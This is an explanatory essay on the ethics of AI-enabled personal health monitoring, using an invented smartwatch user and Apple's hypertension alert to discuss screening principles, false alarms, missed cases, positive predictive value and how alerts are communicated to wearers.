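# Ethical issues in AI-enabled personal health monitoring: harms, consent and the cascade of care

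## What personal health monitoring is and why it raises ethical questions

Personal health monitoring is the repeated or continuous measurement of a person's body or behaviour outside the clinic, using a device they wear, carry or keep at home, such as a smartwatch, ring, wristband, phone, blood pressure cuff or bed sensor. Doctors have long sent patients home with heart monitors, but now people with no diagnosis buy sensors themselves, and AI software interprets the signal before any doctor sees it. A person who feels well can therefore learn of a possible illness from a watch, and go on to have appointments, tests and treatment of uncertain value.

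This could happen to many people. Yale researchers analysed three rounds of a US survey with 17,395 respondents and found that the share of adults using a wearable device rose from 30.2% in 2020 to 41.1% in 2024, as TechNews reported in *穿戴裝置越來越普及，醫療端卻無法充分利用收集的大量數據* (2026). Owners are typically healthier and wealthier than other people, according to the Rock Health survey that Olsen (2026) covered in *More Americans own wearables, connected health devices*. McNeal (2026) reported in *Everyone says they want to share wearable data with doctors* that actual sharing with clinicians stayed low in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Many wearers may therefore first tell a doctor about their data when they receive an alert.

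### What the devices measure and what the AI adds

The main sensing technique is photoplethysmography (PPG), which measures the pulse optically. The device shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. That amount changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels, so the device can measure the interval between beats. Other sensors record movement and skin temperature, and some watches can also take an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Software uses these few signals to estimate many other measures, including sleep and fitness. Some trackers have no screen, and these gained ground in the second quarter of 2026 while wrist-device shipments fell 2% (Oberoi, 2026, *Wearables are splitting into two camps, and Garmin is winning one*).

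In its simplest role, AI labels the measurements a device takes. Software on the Apple Watch checks the timing of the wearer's pulse in the background and notifies them if the pattern suggests atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that often has no symptoms and raises the risk of stroke. *Ethical Challenges With Smartwatch-Based Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* (Predel and Steger, 2021) describes a second measurement, which the wearer starts by putting a finger on the watch's crown. The watch records a single-lead ECG, and an algorithm classifies it as normal rhythm, AF or inconclusive but cannot recognise a heart attack.

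Symptom Radar, a feature of the sensor ring made by the Finnish company Oura, compares the wearer's temperature, heart rate and breathing with that person's own recent history and flags unusual changes. Wearables are best at noticing breaks from the body's usual patterns, according to Shanklin (2026) in *How your smartwatch and AI might detect early signs of illness*. But these changes have many possible causes. In *Challenges and recommendations for wearable devices in digital health*, Canali, Schiaffonati and Aliverti (2022) give the example of wearables wrongly detecting COVID-19 from a raised heart rate, which influenza also causes.

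The most recent addition to personal health monitoring is written advice. In late 2025 Google began to offer some Fitbit users a health coach that runs on Gemini, its large language model (software trained on huge quantities of text to generate text). The wearer can ask why last night's sleep was poor and get an answer based on their own readings. Oura has a similar adviser. It is much harder to establish in advance how often such advice will be wrong, because free text has no fixed set of answers. A heart-rhythm classifier, by comparison, has only a few possible outputs, so researchers can check it against a clinical ECG.

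Canali and colleagues point out that how good a measurement has to be depends on what it is used for. A rate of false alarms that hardly matters for fitness tracking may be far too high once the same signal is used to decide whether a person should isolate at home. The sensor and the pulse are the same in both cases, and the wearer may not have noticed that the use has changed.

### One alert, and the words for what follows

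Graham, an invented user, is 47, has no symptoms, and buys a watch because he has taken up running. During setup he accepts several health features, one of which checks his pulse for irregularity. Five months later, he gets an alert that his heart rhythm shows signs of atrial fibrillation (AF). He reads the explanation, then searches the web, which frightens him more than the alert did. He takes an ECG with the watch, which is normal, and takes four more that evening. The next day he rings his GP, who examines him and orders blood tests and a full ECG. These are normal too, but AF can come and go, so the GP refers him to a cardiologist. The cardiologist gives him an adhesive patch that records his heart for two weeks and books an ultrasound scan. The patch picks up one episode of AF lasting a few minutes. The scan shows a slightly widened aorta, which is unrelated to his rhythm but needs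 a scan every year. Graham and the cardiologist discuss whether he should take an anticoagulant, a drug that lowers the risk of clots and stroke but raises the risk of bleeding. The watch company has five months of his pulse data on file, and his next insurance application includes a question about heart conditions.

Doctors use the term *cascade of care* for the calls, visits, tests and treatments that follow from an initial finding, each prompting the next.

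It began with *screening*, the testing of people without symptoms to find disease early. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968) is the standard account, which the World Health Organization commissioned from a British medical officer and a Swedish clinical chemist. They adopted an American definition from 1951, under which a screening test sorts apparently well people who probably have a disease from those who probably do not, and leaves the diagnosis to a physician. They also distinguished screening from ordinary medicine in a way that matters for Graham. In ordinary medicine a patient arrives with a complaint, whereas a person being screened is presumably well and has been approached by someone else. They preferred the word "surveillance" for screening repeated over a long period, which is close to what a watch does when it samples the pulse for years.

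A *false positive* is a positive result in someone who does not have the condition. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more people who have the condition. Wilson and Jungner illustrated this with blood tests for anaemia in 100 people, 20 of them anaemic. With a strict cut-off, the test caught 15 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 2 healthy people. With a looser one, it caught 19 and wrongly flagged 10. The watch company made the same kind of choice when it set the threshold for flagging Graham's pulse.

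*Overdiagnosis* is a different problem, in which the test correctly detects a condition that would never have harmed the person. If Graham's few minutes of AF would never have led to a stroke, he is overdiagnosed, but neither he nor his cardiologist can find out whether he is.

The last term is *incidental finding*, a result that may call for action but is unrelated to the reason for measuring. The widened aorta is a reasonable example, since the cardiologist ordered the scan because of the rhythm. Predel and Steger use the term this way for what later tests may reveal after an alert, and they point out that genetics and medical imaging already have ethical guidelines for such findings.

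The alert doesn't fit the definition of an incidental finding well, because the definition assumes that somebody ordered a measurement for a reason, and Graham ordered nothing. If the reason was his running, the alert is as incidental as the finding about the aorta. If the reason was the manufacturer's purpose in building the feature, the alert is not incidental, because the feature exists to produce it.

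The label given to an unexpected health result affects what duties follow from it. In a hospital or a research study, whoever ordered the test has to decide whether an unexpected result matters, tell the patient, and arrange what comes next. Nobody has that responsibility when a watch flags a heart rhythm during someone's workday. It seems clearer to treat the alert as a positive screening result that the wearer never requested, and to keep "incidental finding" for things that later tests turn up by accident. This raises the question of whether the screening was justified, which can be assessed with an established checklist.

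### Screening without a programme

Wilson and Jungner offered ten principles as a guide to planning. In slightly simplified wording:

1. The condition is an important health problem.
2. An accepted treatment exists for people with recognised disease.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The condition has a recognisable latent or early symptomatic stage.
5. A suitable test exists.
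6. The population finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors adequately understand how the condition develops, including the passage from latent to declared disease.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat as patients.
9. The cost of finding cases, diagnosis and treatment included, is in proportion to spending on medical care as a whole.
10. Case-finding is a continuing process and not a single project.

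Schielen (2025), in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, traced much of this well-known list to American work from the preceding fifteen years, including a set of ten criteria from 1955 that closely resembles it. If anything, this adds to the list's standing, since several groups had arrived at much the same demands. The four that recur in every version Schielen compared are treatment, facilities, a suitable test and public acceptance.

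None of the ten screening principles binds a company that adds a feature to a watch. A health ministry would normally work through them before inviting anyone to a test, whereas a manufacturer can reach millions of users with a software update. The feature meets some of the principles anyway. Atrial fibrillation is an important problem with a silent stage (1 and 4), people evidently accept the test, since they pay for it (6), and the watch measures continuously, which more than satisfies the tenth principle. Regulators may ask for evidence that the test is accurate (5).

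The gap lies in the other five. The company does not have to check that clinics have room for the people it alerts (3), or that doctors agree on what to do about AF detected only by a watch (8). It does not have to weigh the cost of follow-up (9), most of which patients, insurers and health services pay. Nor does it have to show that brief, silent AF develops in the same way as the AF doctors already treat (7), or that treating it helps (2). Predel and Steger reported in 2021 that there was still little evidence on whether people with such silent AF should receive anticoagulants.

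Wilson and Jungner would have regarded the lack of a proven treatment as the serious omission. They called treatment "perhaps the most important" criterion, and warned that alerting a person to a condition can do harm if earlier treatment has no proven benefit. They saw no case for alerting people to borderline results until the evidence was available, and anyone who did receive such a result should presumably be told that they were not diseased. They also worried that once doctors believed early treatment worked, a trial that withheld it from half the participants would seem unethical, and the belief would go untested. Alerting millions of people before the trials are finished could plausibly have the same effect.

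A defender of the watch can reply that the principles bind public bodies, which approach citizens uninvited and spend public money, whereas an adult who buys a watch has made a private choice. The reply has some merit, because the principles were written in the expectation that screening would have more pitfalls when a public agency does it than when a personal physician does. But Graham chose a running watch, not a screening test, and a wearer has neither an agency to organise the follow-up nor a doctor who knew their history when the test began.

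More recent screening principles are even harder to apply to consumer devices. *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process* (Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues, 2018) condensed 367 principles from 41 published sets into twelve. Half of the twelve concern the programme around the test. They include requirements for informed choice, a formal system to counsel and refer participants, and good evidence that the benefits outweigh harms such as overdiagnosis. These six principles cannot be applied to a feature on a watch, because it has no programme around it.

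### The four principles of medical ethics

The screening principles are meant for planners. For individual cases, medical ethicists most often use four principles set out by the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for autonomy (people decide about their own bodies, with adequate information), beneficence (act for their benefit), non-maleficence (avoid harming them) and justice (distribute benefits and burdens fairly).

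Predel and Steger applied the four principles of beneficence, autonomy, justice and non-maleficence to atrial fibrillation (AF) alerts. They found that the alerts mainly benefit people who already have a diagnosis, who can check their rhythm before taking a tablet or see whether a procedure has worked. Tracking can support autonomy by making people better informed about their own illness, but they found that a few screens of text cannot replace a conversation with a doctor, so nobody can presume informed consent. They also raised concerns about justice. People over 65 are more likely to have AF but made up only 4.6% of American smartwatch users, and participants in Apple's large study of its own alert were on average 41 years old and 68% white. They judged that the alerts violate non-maleficence outright, because false alarms cause anxiety and can lead to unnecessary tests and to bleeding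 from unnecessary drugs.

That last verdict is too quick. As they acknowledge, every screening programme harms some of the people it tests, so if harm to some were enough to violate the principle, no programme could pass. The four principles have to be weighed against each other, and the answer depends on how much harm and good there is. *When Tech is On You, In You, Over You, and More* (Schmidt, 2025) quotes James Hughes, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston who weighs them the other way, as calling the potential harm from wearables "minimal compared to their benefits". That is also a judgement about the amount of harm and good, which neither side can settle from principles alone.

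### How the earlier literature framed the field

Brent Mittelstadt and co-workers at De Montfort University did much of the early work mapping these issues. In *Ethical Issues of Personal Health Monitoring*, Mittelstadt, Fairweather and colleagues (2011) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers had no common definition of personal health monitoring and seldom discussed its ethics in depth. They also noted that consent is a problem because people cannot fully understand what monitoring will mean for them until they have lived with it.

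Three years later, the same group's *The Ethical Implications of Personal Health Monitoring* (Mittelstadt, Fairweather and colleagues, 2014) enlarged the review to 68 articles and sorted the concerns into eight themes. Privacy came up most often, in 39 articles, followed by autonomy, in 31. The others were obtrusiveness, stigma and identity, social isolation, the delivery of care, safety, and medicalisation, by which they meant the intrusion of medical awareness into home life and a person's sense of self. To connect these themes, they used the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between the "lifeworld" of home, family and habit and the "system" of institutions, rules and money. On this view, a monitor in the home can let the hospital's concerns take over private life.

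That picture fits the people those articles were about. Of the 68 articles, 52 dealt with elderly users and only 3 with healthy ones. Typically, carers had installed sensors to extend hospital care into a frail person's home. Graham, by contrast, was at home and well when a consumer product led him to go to the hospital. The 2014 review does mention overdiagnosis, but only as one item under medicalisation, a theme that 11 articles touched on.

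By 2017 consumer devices had a larger place in the discussion. Mittelstadt (2017), in *Ethics of the health-related internet of things*, grouped the ethical problems under devices, data and the practice of care, and separated patients with clinical equipment from consumers with fitness trackers. He thought stigma attaches mostly to clinical equipment, since people are happy to be seen wearing a fitness tracker. He also argued that consent weakens when users forget that a sensor is running, and that they may need to renew their consent from time to time. He was thinking mainly of sensors in homes and care facilities, but someone who accepted a heart-rhythm feature while setting up a running watch five months ago has very likely forgotten that it is on.

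## How often alerts are wrong

Graham did have AF, if only for a few minutes, so his alert was correct. Many other alerts go to people who don't have the condition, and devices also miss many people who do. The Apple Watch's hypertension feature is a good example because Apple, regulators in two countries and an independent research group have all published figures on it. Hypertension, or blood pressure that stays too high, rarely causes symptoms but can lead to heart attack, stroke and kidney disease over the years.

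### From pulse to alert

The watch records the pulse optically, and software looks for patterns that tend to accompany high blood pressure (Apple, 2025). The watch never measures blood pressure itself.

The sensor records 60 seconds of pulse about every two hours. Software uses the watch's motion sensor to discard any recording made while the wearer was not sitting still. A deep-learning model reduces each remaining recording to a set of numbers describing the shape of the pulse wave. Apple trained this model on pulse recordings without any blood pressure data. A second, simpler model, trained on people who had also taken cuff readings at home, turns the numbers into a risk score. More than 86,000 people supplied data for the first model and more than 9,800 for the second, according to FDA (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance summary.

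In the last step, software drops the scores recorded during sleep and averages the rest over 30 days. If the average is above a fixed threshold, the wearer gets a notification of possible hypertension. Otherwise, a new 30-day period begins.

Apple Watch wearers never see a blood pressure figure. When Phelan asked about this in *Apple explains how its new Watch can measure how hard your heart*, Sumbul Desai, Apple's vice president of health, said that blood pressure varies so much from minute to minute that the team kept getting outliers, and that an aggregate over 30 days worked better.

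Errors can enter at any of these steps. The shape of the pulse wave reflects how the blood vessels respond to each heartbeat, which is related to blood pressure but not the same. The accuracy of cuffless devices also depends on posture, movement and blood flow to the skin, according to the review *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)*. Discarding poor recordings helps but leaves gaps. A wearer with too little usable data gets no notification, just like a wearer whose scores were low.

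### Choosing the threshold

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag. A threshold that misses fewer people with the condition also flags more people without it, as in Wilson and Jungner's anaemia example. Apple's team plotted both measures across a range of thresholds and chose a threshold with high specificity. In the final study, sensitivity was 41.2% and specificity was 92.3%, so about 59% of wearers with hypertension got no alert and about 8% of those without it got one.

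In a Stanford talk reported in *From the Ward to the Wrist* (Handler, 2025), Desai said her team accepted lower sensitivity because, with so many users, false alarms could flood clinics and teach people to ignore notifications. Steve Waydo, Apple's director for health sensing, made the same case in an interview republished as longform.social's *How Apple built hypertension notifications for Apple Watch* (2026). He said that catching more cases would also mean notifying more people who did not need it, which he thought would undermine the whole feature.

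These arguments are reasonable, but they are about which people should bear the errors, and accuracy figures can't settle that. A false alarm from this feature does fairly little harm at first. Apple asks the wearer to log cuff readings at home for seven days before seeing a clinician, and many people without hypertension will find their readings are normal. A missed case may mean years of untreated high blood pressure. On that comparison alone, Apple should probably have set the threshold lower. Screening tests usually aim for high sensitivity for this reason, as the blog Live in the Future points out.

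The large number of users, however, is a reason to avoid sending more alerts. In *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension*, Folmsbee imagined 10 million users, a fifth of them with undiagnosed hypertension. With rounded versions of Apple's figures, 820,000 people would get a correct alert, 640,000 would get a false one, and 1.18 million with hypertension would get none. Folmsbee, who works in primary care in Chicago, argues that sending nearly 1.5 million people to overloaded clinics is bad for public health however accurate the watch is. A lower alert threshold would send even more people to clinics.

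The companies that choose the threshold probably also face pressure towards high specificity, whether or not it is best for wearers. Someone who gets a false alarm may complain or turn the feature off, but someone whose hypertension goes undetected can't tell that the watch missed it. Apple can't count the misses either, because its privacy rules keep its teams from seeing how alerts perform in use, according to longform.social.

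Regulators did not demand much sensitivity either. According to the *Review Summary* (2026) from Japan's medical devices agency, PMDA, the study's preset goals were 90% specificity and 30% sensitivity, so a version that missed seven in ten people with hypertension would have met the sensitivity goal.

A better algorithm can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. Google Research announced a rival detector in November 2026 in *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors*. *Smartwatch AI Outperforms In-Clinic Hypertension Screening* (Yesil, 2026) reports that it caught 65.8% of cases at 90% specificity in a study of 196 people. An initial office blood pressure check caught 55.3% at the same specificity. Google compared its detector with a week of 24-hour blood pressure monitoring, while Apple used home cuff readings, so the results do not show exactly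 how much better Google's detector is. They do suggest that a watch can catch more than 41% of cases.

Apple's figures may change too. When the FDA cleared the feature, it also approved a plan that lets Apple, without a new application, retrain the model, change the rule for sending a notification or require less data. Apple must show that the new version performs no worse than the first. *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better* (Christoffel, 2026) reported in August that an upgrade was under FDA review.

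### How Apple tested the feature

Apple enrolled 2,229 adults without a hypertension diagnosis. Some had no known risk factors, and others were at higher risk because of past blood pressure readings or other factors. For 30 days they wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day and measured their blood pressure at home, morning and night, with an ordinary upper-arm cuff. Following American guidelines, Apple counted anyone whose readings averaged 130/80 mm Hg or more as having hypertension.

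The main analysis covered the 1,863 participants with enough data. The watch flagged 241 of the 585 who had hypertension. It also flagged 99 of the 1,278 who did not. Among those with hypertension, it flagged 151 of the 281 people with stage 2 (135/85 or more in this study) and 90 of the 304 with stage 1.

That makes 340 alerts, 241 correct and 99 false. Of the false alerts, 53 went to people with "elevated" blood pressure, just under the line for hypertension, and 46 went to people with normal blood pressure. The share of alerts that were wrong therefore depends on the definition of the disease. By the American definition, 29% were wrong. The share would be 56% if only alerts for stage 2 hypertension counted as correct, and 14% if only alerts to people with normal blood pressure counted as wrong. Apple leans towards the last view, arguing that people with elevated blood pressure may benefit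 from talking to a doctor early.

Folmsbee complained that Apple's paper leaves out much of what a journal would require, such as how Apple found the participants, whether they took their readings correctly and whether they knew about their alerts. These complaints are fair, and they matter because people who agree to take readings twice a day for 30 days may also wear a watch more carefully than most owners do.

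Apple did choose the stricter method in one respect. When it calculated sensitivity, it counted people with hypertension as misses if the watch had collected too little data on them. The PMDA's table lists 15 such people, though its counts differ slightly from those in Apple's paper.

That choice can make a large difference. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* (Sîngeap, Corneanu and colleagues, 2025) reviews five studies of wearable ECGs. In one, the Apple Watch's ECG had a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 100% for AF when patients could repeat an unclear recording. When the researchers counted unclassifiable recordings as errors, the figures fell to 66.2% and 73.4%. The higher figures are not misleading in themselves, because someone at home can usually try again, as Graham did, but they depend on the wearer trying until the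 recording is good enough.

### What an alert means for different wearers

Sensitivity and specificity do not tell a person who gets an alert what they most want to know, which is how likely it is to be right. That is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on the prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested:

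PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line is the share of all users who get a correct alert, and the bottom adds those who get a false one. About 14% of eligible American adults under 30 have undiagnosed hypertension, compared with about 45% of those aged 60 or over. If the feature performs equally well at all ages, these are the results per 1,000 users:

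| Per 1,000 users | Under 30 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Have hypertension, get an alert | 58 | 185 |
| Have hypertension, get no alert | 82 | 265 |
| No hypertension, get an alert | 66 | 42 |
| No hypertension, get no alert | 794 | 508 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 47% | 81% |
| Chance of hypertension despite no alert | about 10% | 34% |

A hypertension alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right for a wearer under 30, but is right about four times in five for a wearer over 60. The older group gets fewer false alerts because fewer of its members are free of hypertension, but it has more than three times as many missed cases.

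Alerts for rare conditions are much more likely to be wrong. When Apple applied for clearance, it compared its feature with Viz HCM, hospital software that checks ECGs for an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. Viz HCM has a specificity of 99.1%, far better than Apple's feature. Yet according to the FDA summary, only 13.7% of its alerts would be right in a population where 2 people in 1,000 have the condition. Almost everyone tested is healthy, so even a small error rate produces more false alerts than there are patients to find.

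The prevalence figures in the table come from a research letter that Jordana Cohen and colleagues, mainly at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Utah, published in *JAMA* in February 2026. They estimated what would happen if everyone eligible used Apple's feature. They took 3,983 participants from a national health survey, representing 127 million American adults, and kept to the people the feature is meant for: those aged 22 or over, not pregnant, unaware of any hypertension and not taking drugs for it. Then they applied Apple's sensitivity and specificity.

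HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* reports that, overall, 69.1% of people who got an alert would have hypertension (95% confidence interval 63.3% to 74.9%), and 79.0% of those who got no alert would not have it (76.6% to 81.3%). The first figure is close to the 70.9% that Apple gave the FDA because hypertension was about as common in Apple's study, at about 31% of participants, as it is nationally.

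Cohen and colleagues also broke the results down by race and ethnicity. An alert raises the probability of hypertension from 36% to 75% for a non-Hispanic Black adult and from 24% to 63% for a Hispanic adult, according to University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability*. MedTech Dive misleadingly described this as variation in the feature's performance. The calculation used the same sensitivity and specificity for everybody, so the differences come entirely from how common undiagnosed hypertension is in each group.

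*Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) reports that an alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.35, and the absence of one multiplies them by 0.64. The first number is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate (0.412 ÷ 0.077), and the second is the miss rate divided by specificity (0.588 ÷ 0.923). Multiplying by 0.64 does not change the odds very much. Cohen and colleagues accordingly called the feature "moderate evidence to rule in hypertension" and "weak evidence to rule out hypertension", as quoted in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert*.

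### Many measures, checked again and again

So far the arithmetic has covered one condition and one 30-day period. But a watch may check heart rate, rhythm, breathing, sleep and blood pressure, and keep checking them for years. If each measure has a chance *a* of giving a false alarm, and a device checks *k* of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − a)^k

If each measure has a false alarm rate of a, the probability that it gives no false alarm is 1 − a, and the probability that k measures all give none is (1 − a)^k. With a false alarm rate of 1% and 12 measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 11%. A manufacturer could truthfully describe each measure as 99% specific, and about one healthy user in nine would still get an alert.

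Real errors are not independent, although the formula treats them like separate rolls of a die. Apple tested this by following people through six separate 30-day periods. With a false alarm rate of 7.7% per period, independent errors would give 38% of people without hypertension at least one false alert. The actual figure was 13.6%, according to the FDA summary. Most of these people got their first false alert in the first month, and new cases tended to decline after that.

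The likely explanation is that something lasting about a person's blood vessels makes their pulse resemble that of someone with hypertension, so the same people trigger the alert repeatedly. Most wearers are therefore less likely to get a false alert than the formula suggests. For the few who keep getting them, a second alert looks like confirmation when it may only be the same mistake. The study included only 187 people without hypertension, so the true share with a false alert could plausibly be anywhere from 7.5% to 19.8%.

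Even so, 13.6% is nearly twice the 7.7% that Apple's main study found for a single period. The larger figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to turn the feature on, because they will probably wear the watch for longer than a month. The feature presumably also finds more true cases over six periods, but the FDA summary gives no figure for this.

Errors in different measures can also occur together. A hard week or a mild infection might raise heart rate, breathing rate and temperature at once, and a loose strap can spoil several readings. The chance of at least one false alarm is then lower than 11%, but several may arrive together and look more convincing than they should. A second measurement is much more useful if it uses a different method, so a blood pressure cuff is a better check on an optical sensor than another month of optical readings.

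### Errors are not the same for everyone

The feature's accuracy varies with age, although the table above assumed it was constant. In Apple's study, people under 60 with hypertension were about 31% less likely to get an alert than older people with the condition, after adjustment for blood pressure, body size and other differences (ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.85). The feature's specificity was about 9% higher in the younger group. The table therefore probably understates missed cases and overstates false alerts among people under 60, with the opposite errors for older users.

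Body size had a similar effect. Among people with hypertension, those with a body mass index of 30 or less were about a third less likely to get an alert than heavier people (ratio 0.67, 0.55 to 0.81). A slim young adult with hypertension is especially likely to be missed, and may also be less likely to suspect a problem. Apple suggested the pattern may reflect more advanced disease in older and heavier people, and the FDA accepted the extra false alerts in those groups because they are at higher risk.

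Melanin absorbs some of the light an optical sensor uses, so the sensor could be less accurate on darker skin. Apple found no significant difference. Sensitivity in people with lighter skin was 1.11 times that in people with the two darkest types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.47. Specificity was almost the same. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the interval is wide enough to include a sensitivity 47% higher in people with lighter skin. Only about 12% of the people analysed had the darkest skin types, and most of them did not have hypertension.

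People with the two darkest skin types may also have been excluded from the analysis more often than others. They made up 15.1% of everyone enrolled but 12.2% of those analysed. If both figures are right, Apple excluded about a third of this group, compared with about one in seven of the rest. Apple lists insufficient watch data, insufficient cuff data and major breaches of the protocol as reasons for exclusion, but does not break these down by skin tone. The sensor may have failed more often on dark skin, or the difference may have had a cause unrelated to the sensor. The figures may also be unreliable, because the same table contains at least one mistake. Its percentages imply that Apple analysed more women than it enrolled.

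Apple reported no clinically meaningful difference by sex or race either. In the FDA summary, however, sensitivity was 41% higher in Hispanic participants than in others (ratio 1.41, 1.07 to 1.88). This difference could be real, but the summary makes 16 comparisons between groups. By the same repeated-testing formula, if the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one spurious difference would be 56%. The result deserves little weight unless another study finds the same thing.

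*Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion (2026)* tested a method of estimating blood pressure with Google's Pixel Watch on 40 people and found larger errors in obese participants. Sîngeap and colleagues found that poor ECG recordings were more common in older adults and in people with pacemakers or movement disorders. One ECG wristband in their review kept a sensitivity of about 94% and a specificity of 100% in people who were standing or had just exercised, though the study had only 114 participants. Apple ignores recordings made while the wearer is moving, which avoids errors from movement but may leave less usable data for someone who is on their feet all day.

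As of 2026, no consumer device that estimates blood pressure without a cuff had passed every applicable test across diverse populations, according to *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*. The groups with gaps in validation included pregnant women, elderly people and people with atrial fibrillation (AF), for whom accurate readings matter most.

### When no alert comes

In Apple's study, the watch missed 344 people with hypertension and wrongly flagged 99 without it, yet most discussions of alerts concentrate on false alarms. *False reassurance*, the mistaken belief that no alert means no disease, is also a harm if it leads someone to skip a test that would have found the disease.

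False reassurance poses the greatest risk to people over 60. They have a 45% chance of undiagnosed hypertension before turning the feature on, and a month without an alert lowers it only to 34%, which is still high enough that a doctor would want to measure their blood pressure. American guidelines recommend a check every year from the age of 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors, according to University of Utah Health. The absence of an alert is not a reason to have these checks less often.

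In a January 2026 editorial in the journal *Hypertension*, researchers from Harvard and elsewhere argued that people expect a screening test to be good at ruling out disease, and that Apple's high blood pressure feature is not. They judged it "not suitable for large-scale, reliable hypertension screening", The Independent reported. Apple says the feature is not a screening test, because it works passively on a device that people wear for other reasons. That seems a weak defence, since a wearer who hears that their watch looks for signs of high blood pressure will reasonably treat it as a test.

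Desai argues more convincingly that an imperfect alert is "better than zero", since most people with undiagnosed hypertension currently get no warning. Of 1.5 million adults screened in one project, 32% had never had their blood pressure measured, according to *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring*. Google's study found that office checks also miss many cases. Bryan Williams, chief scientific and medical officer at the British Heart Foundation, told The Independent that alerts would prompt some wearers to get a proper check, but warned them not to rely on the watch alone.

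Whether the feature does more good than harm depends on how many wearers would have been tested anyway, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Take 100 wearers with hypertension and suppose that a share *q* of them would have learned of it through ordinary check-ups. The watch alerts 41, and the alert makes a difference to those who would not otherwise have found out, which is 41 × (1 − q). Of the 59 it misses, suppose that a share *d* of those who would have had a check-up now skip it. That costs 59 × q × d diagnoses. The gains and losses balance when:

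d = 0.70 × (1 − q) ÷ q

If half of wearers with undiagnosed hypertension would have found out without the watch, false reassurance would cancel the watch's benefit only if it deterred 70% of the people the watch missed who would otherwise have had a check-up, which is hard to believe. If 90% would have found out anyway, deterring 8% would be enough. The calculation overstates the benefit by assuming that everyone who gets an alert acts on it, but it also ignores the value of finding hypertension earlier.

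Desai's reply is therefore strongest for people who never see a doctor. Watch owners tend to be healthier and wealthier than average, and many probably have check-ups, so the benefit is likely to be smaller than one would expect from the national figures for undiagnosed hypertension. Cohen and colleagues modelled the accuracy of the alerts but did not measure whether people skip tests because their watch has not alerted them. Apple tries to prevent people from skipping tests by reminding them during setup that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification, but this helps only if they read and remember the reminder.

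## What users are told about an alert

A wearer who gets an alert may want to know what the device measured, why the measurement set off an alert, how likely the alert is to be right, and what to do next. Answering one of these questions well may not answer the others. For example, a wearer could learn exactly how the sensor times their pulse and still not know whether to believe the result.

### An alert, a score and a piece of advice

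The table compares a rhythm alert like Graham's with two other things a wearable might show him: a daily "readiness" score, which rates how prepared the body is for exertion, and an answer from an AI coach.

| | Rhythm alert | Readiness score | AI coach's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was measured | Timing of the pulse | Several signals, such as sleep and heart rate, merged into one number | Whatever readings the software retrieved for the question |
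| Why it came out this way | The beats were irregular | A formula that the company may not publish | The model writes a reason, which the data may not support |
| How likely it is to be right | Researchers can measure this, but Graham sees no figure | Unclear, because "right" has no agreed meaning | Unknown, and the answer may change if he asks again |
| What to do next | See a doctor | Train or rest | Anything from an earlier bedtime to a doctor's appointment |

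The rhythm alert is the easiest to evaluate because atrial fibrillation (AF) has an agreed definition, so researchers can work out how often the alert is right. They can't do this for a readiness score of 62 until the company specifies what the score should predict. It could be meant to predict running pace, tiredness or the start of an infection, and it might predict one of these well and the others badly.

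The measurements that go into a score are uncertain too. According to *Consumer-oriented (wearable) sleep technology*, researchers have not tested the validity of sleep trackers enough, and broken sleep makes the readings less accurate and less complete. *From data to action* sensibly proposes asking whether a particular output is trustworthy enough for the decision at hand, rather than whether the device is valid in general. A readiness score may be good enough for choosing between a long run and a short one, but not for deciding whether to see a doctor.

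People respond to such numbers even when they are wrong. David Shaywitz's *Wellness Tech* (Timmerman Report, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers altered the step counts that people saw on an Apple Watch. Everyone walked about 7,000 steps a day. After four weeks, those who saw a count 40% too low were eating worse, felt worse, and had higher blood pressure and heart rates than those who saw the true count. A count 40% too high made no difference. A low readiness score could plausibly do similar harm, and the wearer would be even less likely to notice that it was wrong.

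### Why a probability may help more than a reason

A faithful explanation of an alert from Apple's hypertension feature would list the numbers the software extracted from the pulse and the weight it gave each one, but this list would mean nothing to the wearer. A simplified explanation might be that the shape of the pulse wave resembled that of people with high blood pressure.

The alert has an estimated 47% chance of being right for a 25-year-old and 81% for a 65-year-old. Apple could truthfully give both wearers that simplified account, but even adding more detail about the pulse wave wouldn't reveal this difference.

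Apple could instead tell the older wearer the probability and the next step in two sentences, such as "Of ten people your age who get this notification, about eight have high blood pressure. Measure yours with a cuff for seven days."

Such a figure is limited because it is an average for a group. A 65-year-old whose blood pressure was normal at a check-up last month has a lower chance of hypertension than the average for that age. The figure also depends on the threshold doctors use to define the disease. Older wearers who get no alert may still have hypertension. They may be the ones who most need a figure, but they receive no notification that could include it.

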